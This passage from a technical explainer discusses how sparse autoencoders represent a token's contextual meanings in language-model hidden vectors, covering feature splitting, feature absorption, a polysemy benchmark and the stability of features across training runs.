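The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight. Every direction must have length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions. A common alternative, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k most active features for each vector.

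Unlike a probe, an autoencoder needs no labels. It also learns nothing about what the network later does with the vectors.

### Two descriptions of one similarity

Suppose three features, a, b and c, have equal length and are at right angles to each other. If the vector for "bank" is a + b in a financial sentence and a + c in a riverside one, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, as in the earlier example of a shared shift.

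If feature a is active on "bank" in any text, feature b on financial text and feature c on text about rivers, the network has one code for the word. But a might instead be active on any noun at the end of a sentence, with b active only on "bank" in financial text and c only on "bank" in text about rivers. The cosine similarity is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second the two vectors share nothing specific to "bank". A researcher can tell the cases apart by checking which other tokens activate each feature.

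But the autoencoder may not find these three features. Even in the first case, it could describe both vectors perfectly with two features, one along a + b and the other along a + c. The financial vector then needs one feature with an activity of √2, the vector's length, instead of two with an activity of 1. This reduces the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours a description with no shared feature for the word, even if the network built both vectors from separate parts.

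The limited size of the dictionary makes a sparse autoencoder less likely to learn a separate feature for each word in each kind of text. Describing 1,000 words in 50 kinds of text takes 50,000 features if every combination has its own, but only 1,050 if there is one feature for each word and one for each kind of text.

### "The" in mathematical text

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found many features for combinations of this kind. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion vectors from the 512 hidden units of a one-layer transformer's feed-forward network. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features.

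One feature in the smallest dictionary was most active on "the" in mathematical text and made words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next. It was also active on adjectives such as "special", which come before the same kinds of noun. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to "the", each in different contexts.

Bricken and colleagues did not expect this and consider two explanations. The sparsity penalty may have merged a feature for "the" with features for the subject of the text, as in the example above. Or the network may really have a separate code for each combination. They think the second explanation is at least partly right. If the network represented "the" and physics separately, its score for each possible next word would have to be the sum of a score for following "the" and a score for appearing in physics.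 A code specific to "the" in physics allows sharper predictions.

This argument is plausible for a one-layer network, where the features affect the output almost directly. It is weaker for a middle layer of a deep network, because later layers can still combine the word with the subject.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the network's weights and trained another autoencoder. It still produced many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file". A feature for "bank" is therefore no evidence that the network learned a code for the word. It is better evidence if the feature has a sensible effect on the network's output, because the autoencoder never has access to that output during training.

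### Feature splitting

With a larger dictionary, one feature often divides into several, which is known as feature splitting. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, Bricken and colleagues found separate features for "the" in machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely as the next word, and in abstract algebra, which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Small dictionaries had a single feature for the token "P" at the start of a word, while larger ones had many, each for different contexts.

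Someone counting the codes for "P" would therefore find one with a small dictionary and many with a large one, although the network and its vectors are the same. Choosing the number of clusters in k-means poses a similar problem. The finer features are not arbitrary, since they make different next words more likely, but a larger dictionary would also divide a continuous cloud of vectors into more features. The split alone therefore doesn't show that the network has several separate codes.

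Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features. They also say that some features may be continuous families, which no finite list describes uniquely. If a token's codes formed such a family, there would be no correct number of them.

### A test on words with several meanings

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether features distinguish a word's meanings. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. In one pair, for example, "space" means outer space in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in the other. They checked whether the most active feature at the word was the same in both sentences, which ideally would happen only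 when the word had the same meaning in both.

For three publicly available autoencoders, the top feature was the same in the following shares of pairs:

| Network | Same meaning | Different meanings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so in Pythia and Gemma the meaning made almost no difference to the top feature. It made a clear difference in GPT-2, but the top feature still stayed the same in most pairs with different meanings. Minegishi and colleagues count these pairs as errors. We would also expect them if GPT-2 has one strong feature for the word and weaker ones for its sense. The test cannot confirm this because, as the researchers acknowledge, the top feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

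They also trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2 small. At layer 4, accuracy rose from 60% with 6,144 features to 67% with 49,152, and was 66% with 98,304. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so there is good evidence that accuracy improves beyond the smallest dictionary, but not that any particular size is best.

The ordinary design with a sparsity penalty did better than TopK and JumpReLU, in which a feature's activity has to pass a threshold. At layer 4 the ordinary design had an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines how often pairs with the same meaning share a top feature with how often pairs that share a top feature have the same meaning. The best TopK version scored 0.66, no better than the 0.67 an autoencoder would get if every pair shared a top feature. The ordinary design was barely sparse, though, with 531 active features for a vector of 768 coordinates.

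Minegishi and colleagues also report that when a word has different meanings in two contexts, its lists of feature activities are less similar than its hidden vectors. They conclude that the autoencoder separates the meanings better. But they make this comparison only for pairs with different meanings. In the "bank" example, replacing three features with two lowers the similarity between the lists of activities from 0.5 to 0 without adding any information. The similarity between two uses with the same meaning might fall just as much.

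### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome kind of splitting. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead.

The "short" feature supplied the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much in the probe's direction. Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for S when it was asked for the word's first letter. Removing only the part of the feature perpendicular to the probe's direction had little effect.

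Absorption happens because "short" always starts with S, so using one feature for both the word and its first letter incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one feature occurs only with another. They found it in every autoencoder they tested on language models, and more often in larger dictionaries and sparser autoencoders. Ordinary splitting is less harmful. One autoencoder had separate features for tokens starting with "l" and "L", but both were easy to find and together they covered the letter.

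Absorption can make one code look like two. Suppose the network's vector for "bank" always contains the direction a, and the word "savings" before it adds a direction s. Since "savings bank" always contains "bank", the autoencoder may learn a feature along a + s and leave the "bank" feature inactive there. The active features then split the contexts into two groups that share no feature for the word, although every hidden vector for "bank" contains a.

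A simple check is to take the dot product of each hidden vector with the direction of the "bank" feature, whether or not the feature is active. In this example, the dot product is 1 in both groups. The researcher can also compare the two features' directions, which here have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

### Whether the same features come back

If a feature represents one of the network's codes, it should reappear when a researcher retrains the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared only 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries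 of 131,000 features, and 42% for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller percentage of their features.

One run had a feature for "the" and other words typical of formal and legal text. The closest feature in the other run had a similarity of 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher with only the first run might have concluded that the network has a special code for "the" in legal documents.

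Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found more agreement between runs, using a looser rule that compares only decoder directions. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8% but no further. Replacing TopK with a sparsity penalty helped more, making 81% of features stable and 0.3% unstable, but the reconstruction then explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

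When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so stability is a useful sign that a feature reflects something the network learned. Automatically generated descriptions of the random network's features could also score well, so a plausible description is not a useful sign of this.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same subspace in every run, so they were not pure noise. A simulation may explain this. When 20 true features all lay in one plane, autoencoders recovered the plane but chose different directions within it from run to run. If the vectors for "bank" vary continuously within a plane, the features for "bank" may divide it just as arbitrarily.

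Stability also depends on k, the number of features active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained three TopK autoencoders on Pythia 70M for each of three values of k. They counted a feature as stable if it had a close match in both other runs. The share of stable features was 64% when k was 64, 56% when it was 128 and only 3% when it was 256. At 256, most features were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

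Lim and colleagues could also use measurements of a single run to predict which features were stable, with an AUROC of 0.87. Features whose directions had close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to reappear. Features such as the many versions of "the" may therefore be more likely to reappear too, because features that split from one another tend to have similar directions.

### Costs and blind spots

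Comparing 200 vectors for "bank" takes 19,900 cosine similarities and no training, while training a sparse autoencoder usually takes at least hundreds of millions of vectors. Public autoencoders are available for some well-known models, but someone studying a small network trained from scratch has to train their own. To follow a split over the network's training, they would need a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, and would then have to tell changes in the network from differences between the autoencoders.

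Features suggest what distinguishes a token's hidden vectors in different contexts, whereas a low cosine similarity shows only that the vectors differ. When Minegishi and colleagues applied the logit lens to the top feature for "space" in each sentence, the outer-space feature was associated with "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and the feature from the other sentence with "occupied" and "vacated".

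A researcher can also break down the line between two centroids:

c_B − c_A ≈ Σ (mean activity of feature i in B − mean activity in A) × dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. The largest terms show which features account for the split. If the same features account for the difference between financial and riverside uses of "shop", the split is probably a shared shift.

The sum is only approximate because it leaves out the reconstruction error. Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK autoencoders left about 11% of the variance unexplained. They could therefore entirely miss a split like the one in the earlier example with 768 coordinates, which accounted for only 2% of the variance. To check, the researcher can repeat the similarity analysis on the reconstructions ĥ and on the errors h − ĥ. If the split appears only in the errors, the features cannot explain it.
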